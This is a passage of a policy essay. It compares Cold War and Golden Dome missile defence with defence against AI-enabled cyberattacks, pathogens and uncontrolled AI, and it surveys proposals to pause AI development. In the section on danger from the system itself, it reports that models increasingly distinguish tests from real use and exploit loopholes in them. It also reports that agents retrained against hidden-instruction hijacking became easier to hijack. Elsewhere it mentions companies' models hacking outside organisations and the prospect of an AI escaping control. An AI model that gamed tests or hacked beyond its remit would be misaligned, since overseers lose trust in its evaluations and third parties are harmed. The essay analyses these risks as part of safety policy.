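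At a conference in Moscow in February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that his government was wrong to delay arms cuts by insisting on limits to SDI, because the Soviet Union could overcome a shield fairly cheaply. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

Later that month Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on resolving the dispute over SDI. In December he and Reagan signed the treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, even though the United States had not given up SDI. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of these missiles. In 1989 the Soviet government also stopped requiring an agreement on SDI before it would sign a treaty cutting long-range weapons, though it reserved the right to leave that treaty if the United States broke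 the ABM Treaty.

The shield therefore prevented an agreement only while Soviet leaders chose to treat it as an obstacle. That choice depended on what they believed about the technology, and they worried less as their scientists studied it and Congress cut the programme's budget.

### Did SDI push Moscow to negotiate?

Reagan's admirers often argue that SDI brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the Geneva talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. In January 1985 they agreed to return for negotiations that also covered space weapons. Gorbachev then spent a large part of two summits trying to limit SDI, so he probably saw it as a threat. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a senior Soviet diplomat at the time, later said that SDI had strengthened the case within the Soviet leadership for arms reductions.

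SDI may well have made Moscow more eager to talk, but it is harder to argue that it produced the agreements. Reagan refused to trade SDI away at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev's most important concession was to stop asking for that trade.

Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control researcher, studied Soviet documents on the response to SDI and concluded that the programme had been an obstacle to disarmament. Soviet weapons designers used it to win approval for their own projects, including space weapons, before the leadership settled for cheaper countermeasures. Gorbachev faced a weak economy and a costly war in Afghanistan, so he had strong reasons to seek arms cuts regardless of SDI.

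On balance, SDI probably helped to restart the talks and then delayed their results.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. Under the previous policy, the United States aimed its defences at rogue states and accidental or unauthorised launches, and relied on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump's order promised a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

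The Pentagon plans to start much smaller. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that by 2028 it would connect existing systems to defend against a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. More advanced technology, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes this as the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically means to carry out the order.

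Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly fulfil Trump's order. Much of the difference probably comes from the longer period and the larger system. The budget office had to draw up its own design because the Pentagon had not published one, and the Pentagon has refused its requests for briefings. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, put the cost as high as $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

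Most of the budget office's figure is for interceptors in space, which would attack missiles while their engines were burning, as SDI's first layer was meant to. The interceptors would have to be close by at launch, but a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. To keep about 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need 7,800 of them in orbit. Each would last about five years before air resistance brought it down, so the country would need some 30,000 over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts the total cost of this layer at $743 billion.

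That is about $74 billion for each missile the layer could engage at once. A rival could respond by launching 11 missiles together. Even if the extra missile and its silo cost $500 million, the cost-exchange ratio would be nearly 150. The ratio is rough because costs may not rise in proportion to the number of missiles, and ground-based interceptors might catch the eleventh. But it would have to be more than 100 times too high for space interceptors to pass Nitze's test.

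The budget office designed this system to stop an attack by a regional power such as North Korea, or a small attack by Russia or China. It said a full-scale attack by either large power would overwhelm the defences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, it also warned that the system might encourage a full-scale attack instead of a small one. Smaller attacks could also be difficult to stop. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* notes that a single Russian submarine acting without authorisation could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

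Guetlein seems to accept the logic of Nitze's test. He told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work in the long run, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. He has also said the Pentagon will drop the space interceptors if they prove too expensive, as The Insider reported in *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

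For now, companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion to develop the interceptors. In late November 2026, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said the Pentagon had removed SpaceX and two other firms from the software contest, and two more from the interceptor hardware work, for performing poorly at the first milestone. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

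Congress may limit the project before any rival has to respond to it. Trump asked for about $18 billion more for 2027 through a special budget bill that Republicans could pass alone, but in September the Republican leader in the Senate said this was unlikely. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut a $17 billion request in its own draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some of them doubt that the country needs the system.

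### How Russia and China have responded

In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the American missile defence plans "deeply destabilizing". They accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first, and said this created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to nuclear arms control, according to Liang's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (2025). They criticised the shield again a year later, according to Cygnus's *Russia, China oppose US missile shield after New START expiry* (2026).

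CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* quotes two Chinese scholars, writing in a journal with links to China's Ministry of State Security, who called the plan a "fundamental break" from the earlier focus on rogue states. They think the United States now wants to stop attacks by great powers. Guetlein's modest plan for 2028 may not reassure Chinese planners, because Trump's order is still in force and they have to think about 2035.

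Another CSIS article, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, argues that the shield is a reasonable response to growing Russian and Chinese threats, and that there is no sign either country wants a balance. The timing supports part of this argument, since Golden Dome can't have caused a Chinese build-up that began years before Trump announced it. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had just over 200 warheads, and satellite pictures showed large new fields of missile silos in 2021. China now has more than 600 warheads. However, Chinese planners may have been worried about earlier American defences or expected larger ones.

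Official complaints are also weak evidence because they are easy to make. A change in what Russia and China build would be better evidence, such as more decoys, more warheads on each missile or more anti-satellite weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* suggests that Congress ask the intelligence agencies to watch for such changes. The agencies may need several years to tell a response to Golden Dome from what Russia or China would have built anyway.

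### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped warheads and limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the shield, Putin first offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. He said Russia would pay particular attention to American plans for interceptors in space. Moscow later said it had received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Trump wanted a better deal that included China. By August, Kommersant reported, Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

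Russia was willing to keep New START's limits while the United States worked on Golden Dome, so the shield does not seem to have ended the treaty. The disagreement was mainly about China, which has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States and so has less reason to accept a cap, as The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains. Russia also wants the British and French arsenals taken into account.

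But the shield could make the treaty harder to replace, because China would be accepting a limit on its small arsenal while the United States built defences that work best against small ones. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* argues that the United States and China now look ready for an arms race.

The treaty's expiry also makes a Russian response cheaper. Some Russian missiles can carry more warheads than they did under the treaty, and Russia has spare warheads in storage, so it could add several hundred without building more missiles. Each would cost well below the $8 million in the example. The United States can do the same. The treaty's cap ruled out this response while it lasted. American inspectors could also visit Russian bases to check compliance, although Russia had suspended inspections by 2023.

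On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

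## How do attack and defence differ when the technology is AI?

The designers of Golden Dome know roughly what they have to stop, because a missile has to be launched from somewhere and follow the laws of physics. People who want to halt AI development worry about several quite different dangers, and a programme that works against one may be useless against another. Criminals or hostile states could use AI to break into computers. Someone could use it to engineer a pathogen. An AI system could also act against its developers' intentions, without any human attacker.

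The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies to all three. AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The report's own findings on cyberattacks, published in February 2026, were already dated by the summer.

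### Software flaws that both sides can find

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compared fields in which researchers must decide whether to publish findings that could help attackers. A software patch is close to an ideal defence because programmers can often write it within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

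AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the advantage in this kind of contest changes as both sides invest more, whereas Jervis had asked whether attack or defence had the advantage. They found that in some contests extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

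Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability a, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which happens with probability a(1 − a), so the attacker can use 100a(1 − a) flaws on average.

When a is 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has repaired one of them, so the attacker can use nine. When both sides improve to 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and can use 25. At 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has repaired 81 of them, which again leaves nine.

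| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Chance that at least one is left | Usable flaws if the defender repairs one in eight of those it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | Over 99.9% | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | Over 99.9% | 80 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 87 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% | 87 |

An attacker may need only one flaw. When a is 0.9, the chance that no usable flaw remains is 0.91 to the power of 100, which is less than one in 10,000. A shop that can survive an occasional break-in gains a lot as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but a power grid operator that can't tolerate even one gains almost nothing until both sides find nearly every flaw. In practice a single flaw doesn't always let an attacker in, but programmers also keep adding new flaws.

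The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, has seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. A defender that searches first benefits from this overlap, because it repairs flaws the attacker would have found. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a new model before anyone else.

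It also assumes that defenders repair what they find. If they repair only a fraction f, the number of usable flaws becomes 100a(1 − fa). When f is below one half, that number always rises with a, so better tools on both sides help the attacker. The last column of the table shows this for a repair rate of one in eight.

### Giving defenders the model first

The AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was clearly better than its predecessors at multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more, including suppliers of power,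 water and healthcare.

These partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the help of an older Anthropic model. These repairs to widely used software are more than SDI ever delivered against Soviet missiles.

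Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic searched this code itself and reported what it found. The May figures come from a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from a later version that Anthropic (2026) published.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
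| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent out more than six new reports for every additional patch. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

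The share of real flaws that maintainers have patched is probably higher than 12%, because some reports were wrong. Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, had examined 34 of his 45 reports by early November. Nineteen described no security flaw, and he had confirmed six as minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But even if half of the unchecked reports were false alarms, maintainers would have patched only about 18% of the real flaws. That share should rise as they work through the backlog, but it is still far below half.

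The same article reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger but marked only 15 more as fixed. The ledger may lag behind the maintainers' work, and VulnCheck has its own products to sell. Still, outsiders have struggled from the start to check Anthropic's claims. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that others can later check that it hasn't changed the record.

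Counting patches is a poor way to measure protection. Researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, but the US government listed only about 200 of them as known to have been exploited. A programme could repair thousands of flaws that nobody would have exploited and still miss one that attackers would use.

Microsoft, with the resources of a large company, issued more than 5,100 security fixes in the same period, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Customers still have to install them, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google reported in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone slow to update may therefore be in more danger after a patch comes out than before. Canonical,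 which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has begun letting customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them, which saves time but risks breaking something.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced a similar initiative, Daybreak, on 12 May (Turner, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). Daybreak built on an existing scheme in which OpenAI vetted people before giving them access to its best cyber models. It had several levels of access, with the most capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for specialised work under controlled conditions.

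OpenAI wanted many more people to have access than Anthropic did at first. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a reasonable objection to Glasswing, because a list of 50 or 200 organisations leaves out most of the hospitals and small firms that criminals attack. But each new user adds to the risk that a password leaks or that someone lies about their purpose.

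Daybreak also tried to address the shortage of people to make repairs. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits offered to help open-source projects turn security findings into fixes, and more than 30 projects signed up, including cURL and Python, according to ITPro. In August OpenAI brought in 16 large security companies, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to put its models into products that defenders already used.

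*OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. The subsidies should help organisations that could not otherwise afford the models.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April, and The Decoder reported that both were far above the trend AISI had measured in earlier models. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

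Defenders have most to fear from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A developer can't withdraw such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two older Anthropic models, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well.

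Four to seven months from April would have ended between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its measurements did not predict when open models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The best closed models kept improving. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. In April, Mythos Preview had completed an easier simulation with weak defences and a route in that its designers had planted. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

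AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI expects that open-weight models could have similar abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

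Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours. That is a demanding standard, since a serious open-source flaw takes two weeks to patch and the usual rules give a software maker 90 days before the finder discloses the flaw publicly.

So far, AI has mostly made real attackers faster. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)). Ordinary security work would have stopped many of these attacks, with or without Mythos Preview. The head start helped organisations that could repair their own software quickly much more than those that relied on volunteers or were slow to install updates.

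### Pathogens

Defenders against a new pathogen have to identify it, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. They can't protect everyone with an automatic update, as they might with software. Their success depends on how long this takes compared with the time an attacker needs to make the pathogen, and on whether they can start before the attack.

Suppose an attacker needs 12 months to make a pathogen and defenders need 11 months to produce and distribute a vaccine. If the defenders learn of the plan on the day the attacker starts, they finish a month before the pathogen is ready. If they learn of it only when people fall ill, they finish 11 months after the first illnesses, however long the attacker took.

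The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that designing a vaccine takes much less time than testing and supplying it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, and many poorer countries had to wait much longer for enough doses. An AI model that designed vaccines instantly would therefore have saved very little time unless it also sped up trials, manufacturing and the work of clinics.

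In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries backed the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Even that could be too slow. If 1,000 people are infected and the number doubles every week, it passes 16 million after 14 weeks, though the real number would probably be lower because people would change their behaviour before then. Some pathogens are also very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine.

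Attackers also face slow steps, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill, which text from a chatbot can't fully replace. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help, but it is a sensible reason for caution when the possible harm is so large.

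Some defences avoid the race because they work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Good ventilation, air filters and well-fitting masks reduce the spread of many airborne diseases. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. These measures resemble Swiss shelters more than missile interceptors. Governments have to pay for them well in advance because they protect people only if they are already in place.

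### When the danger comes from the system itself

If the danger is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, they have to change the system itself, much as weapons designers wanted to put insensitive explosive into warheads. Developers can't build the system safely without this kind of research. Until they know how to make a more capable system do what they intend, a safety programme doesn't give the same protection as a halt. A halt keeps the system from being built, while the research might eventually show that it is safe to build.

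It is also hard to tell whether the research has worked, because an AI model, unlike a missile, may detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before releasing a model. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks, but most of these arrangements were voluntary.

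Safety training can even backfire. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and attackers commonly try to hijack them by hiding instructions in web pages or documents the agents will read. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained agents on a larger collection of these attacks. The agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests, Help Net Security reported. The experiment concerned human attackers, but it is a reason not to assume that more safety training makes AI safer.

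Defences built against human attackers would help a little against an AI system that escaped its developers' control. The system would probably need to break into other computers, and patched software would make that harder. But the scaling example is discouraging, because the system might need only one usable flaw and might be better at finding flaws than the people defending the network.

### Should governments speed up defence?

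Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for speeding up defence in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He offered this as an alternative both to accelerating every technology and to putting a few governments or companies in charge of AI. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he also wanted the d to suggest decentralisation and democracy.

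Buterin argued that people are safer and freer where defence is easy, because they don't need a powerful protector. Inventors and funders have some choice about which technologies come first, so they should favour those that help people protect themselves, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had long recommended a similar approach, which he called differential technological development.

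This approach needs no treaty. A hospital that repairs its software is safer even if no other country cooperates, whereas a moratorium may achieve little if a rival ignores it. Secure software and clean air are also unlikely to frighten a rival the way a missile shield does, because they don't stop anyone from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

Buterin did not treat defence as a complete substitute for a halt. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. He preferred to first try making AI users and developers legally liable for harm.

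Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were more doubtful in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), citing SDI. Decades of spending on missile defence have not given the United States a way to stop a large nuclear attack, so money and talent don't guarantee a working defence. They put more weight on deterrence, in which each state could threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and on keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

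The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is a better precedent for defence against pathogens than for defence of software. Its interceptors would have cost more than the extra missiles needed to overcome them, a problem that software patches avoid. With a pathogen, defenders have to protect people one at a time, and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected on broader grounds. They worried about losing control of AI systems as well as about misuse, and doubted that defences would keep up if many companies and countries kept building more capable models. They wanted governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Their argument is strongest for loss of control, because neither vaccines nor software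 patches address its cause. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where Mozilla and others have shown that defenders can fix many software flaws in a few weeks.

### Defences that need the models a pause would stop

Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview can both find and fix flaws because of its general ability to understand and change complex software. The company did not train it as a separate security tool. A government therefore can't easily allow the defensive model and forbid the offensive one. If a pause had begun in early 2026, before Anthropic finished the model, Mozilla would have had to look for those 271 flaws with a weaker tool.

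Edward Teller and his colleagues made a similar argument in 1957, when they told Eisenhower that only more tests would produce a clean bomb. AI companies have better evidence, because Mythos Preview has already led to repairs. But they also have a commercial reason to say that safety depends on their next model. By late 2026 repairs were held up by the work of checking, reporting and patching flaws, as Anthropic itself said, rather than by a shortage of models. Publicly available models could already find many of these flaws, and a pause on training new models would not have to stop people from using existing ones.

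In the scaling example, defenders gain more from time to make repairs than from a better model. Suppose a pause holds both sides at a = 0.9 while maintainers go from repairing one in eight of the flaws they find to repairing all of them. The number of usable flaws falls from 80 to 9. If developers instead continue to a = 0.99 and the repair rate stays at one in eight, the number rises to 87.

The result changes if attackers ignore the pause. Suppose the pause holds defenders at 0.5, and they repair every flaw they find, while a hostile state reaches 0.9. The attacker can then use 45 flaws, compared with nine if the defenders had also reached 0.9. A pause that binds only the defenders could therefore leave them worse off, especially if it began before they had good tools.

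For pathogens, a pause might delay models that could speed up vaccine design, but it would not stop anyone from installing air filters or building vaccine factories. A pause conflicts most with defence against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Researchers can learn a lot from existing models, but some failures may appear only in more capable ones, and building such models to study them could create the danger that a pause is supposed to prevent. During the test moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos got around a similar problem by keeping their experiments tiny. AI researchers can also experiment on small models, but nobody knows how well the results will carry over to much larger ones.

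## What has been offered instead of an AI pause, and what became of the demand?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter to ask AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that the companies use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Governments and companies soon began some of this safety work, but no company paused.

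### The first offers

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House, promising among other things to test models before release and protect them from theft. In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Companies could support all of these measures without slowing their training of larger models.

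Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for an "Apollo Program" for AI safety in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* because he thought slowing down was impossible. He argued that useful technologies almost always spread. Harrison (2023), who recounts Suleyman's argument and proposal in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that even if every technology spreads in the end, a short delay to AI might matter a great deal.

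OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, on research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. Even so, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen unnamed people, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Outsiders could not check these accounts because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

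These offers are hard to blame for the failure of the pause letter. No major government had proposed a pause before the offers began, so in the campaign model, the chance of winning one was probably too low for a programme to make much difference.

### Promises to stop if safety fell behind

Some companies promised to pause under certain conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies said they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

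These promises weakened as competition increased. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

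*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a later remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the kind of lead that would oblige it to stop. The company can fairly say that stopping alone might only help a less careful rival, but it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Nobody else was party to that promise, so Anthropic could change it by publishing a new document.

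### Pacing instead of pausing

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were also asking for slower progress. In June, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, staff at AI companies published an open letter on "pacing" AI development.

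KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of embarrassing incidents that followed. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google disclosed another on 18 September.

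Earlier in September, Amodei (2026) had responded to the Hugging Face attack and to AI's growing role in building newer AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, had separated these two ideas in March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He used "safety progress" for learning to build more capable AI safely, and "capability restraint" for holding back development when safety requires it. The companies' offers in 2023 had mostly concerned safety progress, so it was a considerable concession for the head of a leading company to say that they needed both.

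But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
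- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. This was a real halt, though OpenAI alone decided when it would end.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord was voluntary and did not limit what they could build. Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his executive order on AI ruled out mandatory licences for new models. His administration therefore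 treated the accord as a substitute for a limit.

### A halt until the rules are ready

Six days before the accord, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. According to The Standard, the House version would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ mathematical operations. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would review that threshold every year.

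A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4. The bill would therefore start the pause at roughly the level that the Future of Life Institute chose in 2023, far below the amount of computation the leading companies were using by 2026.

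During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already public. Taken literally, this rule would also stop a developer from retraining an existing model to remove a dangerous fault. The 1992 law on nuclear tests dealt with a similar problem by allowing a small number of safety tests. A pause on AI would probably need a similar exception, which would give companies a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety work".

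After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Researchers have found that current models sometimes deceive people in experiments, so the scope of the ban would depend largely on how the new department applied the definition.

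Even some people who worry about superintelligence found this too strict. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Others, including people in the industry, objected to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on it.

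### The offers of 30 November

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called on the party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda. By the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a new proposal.

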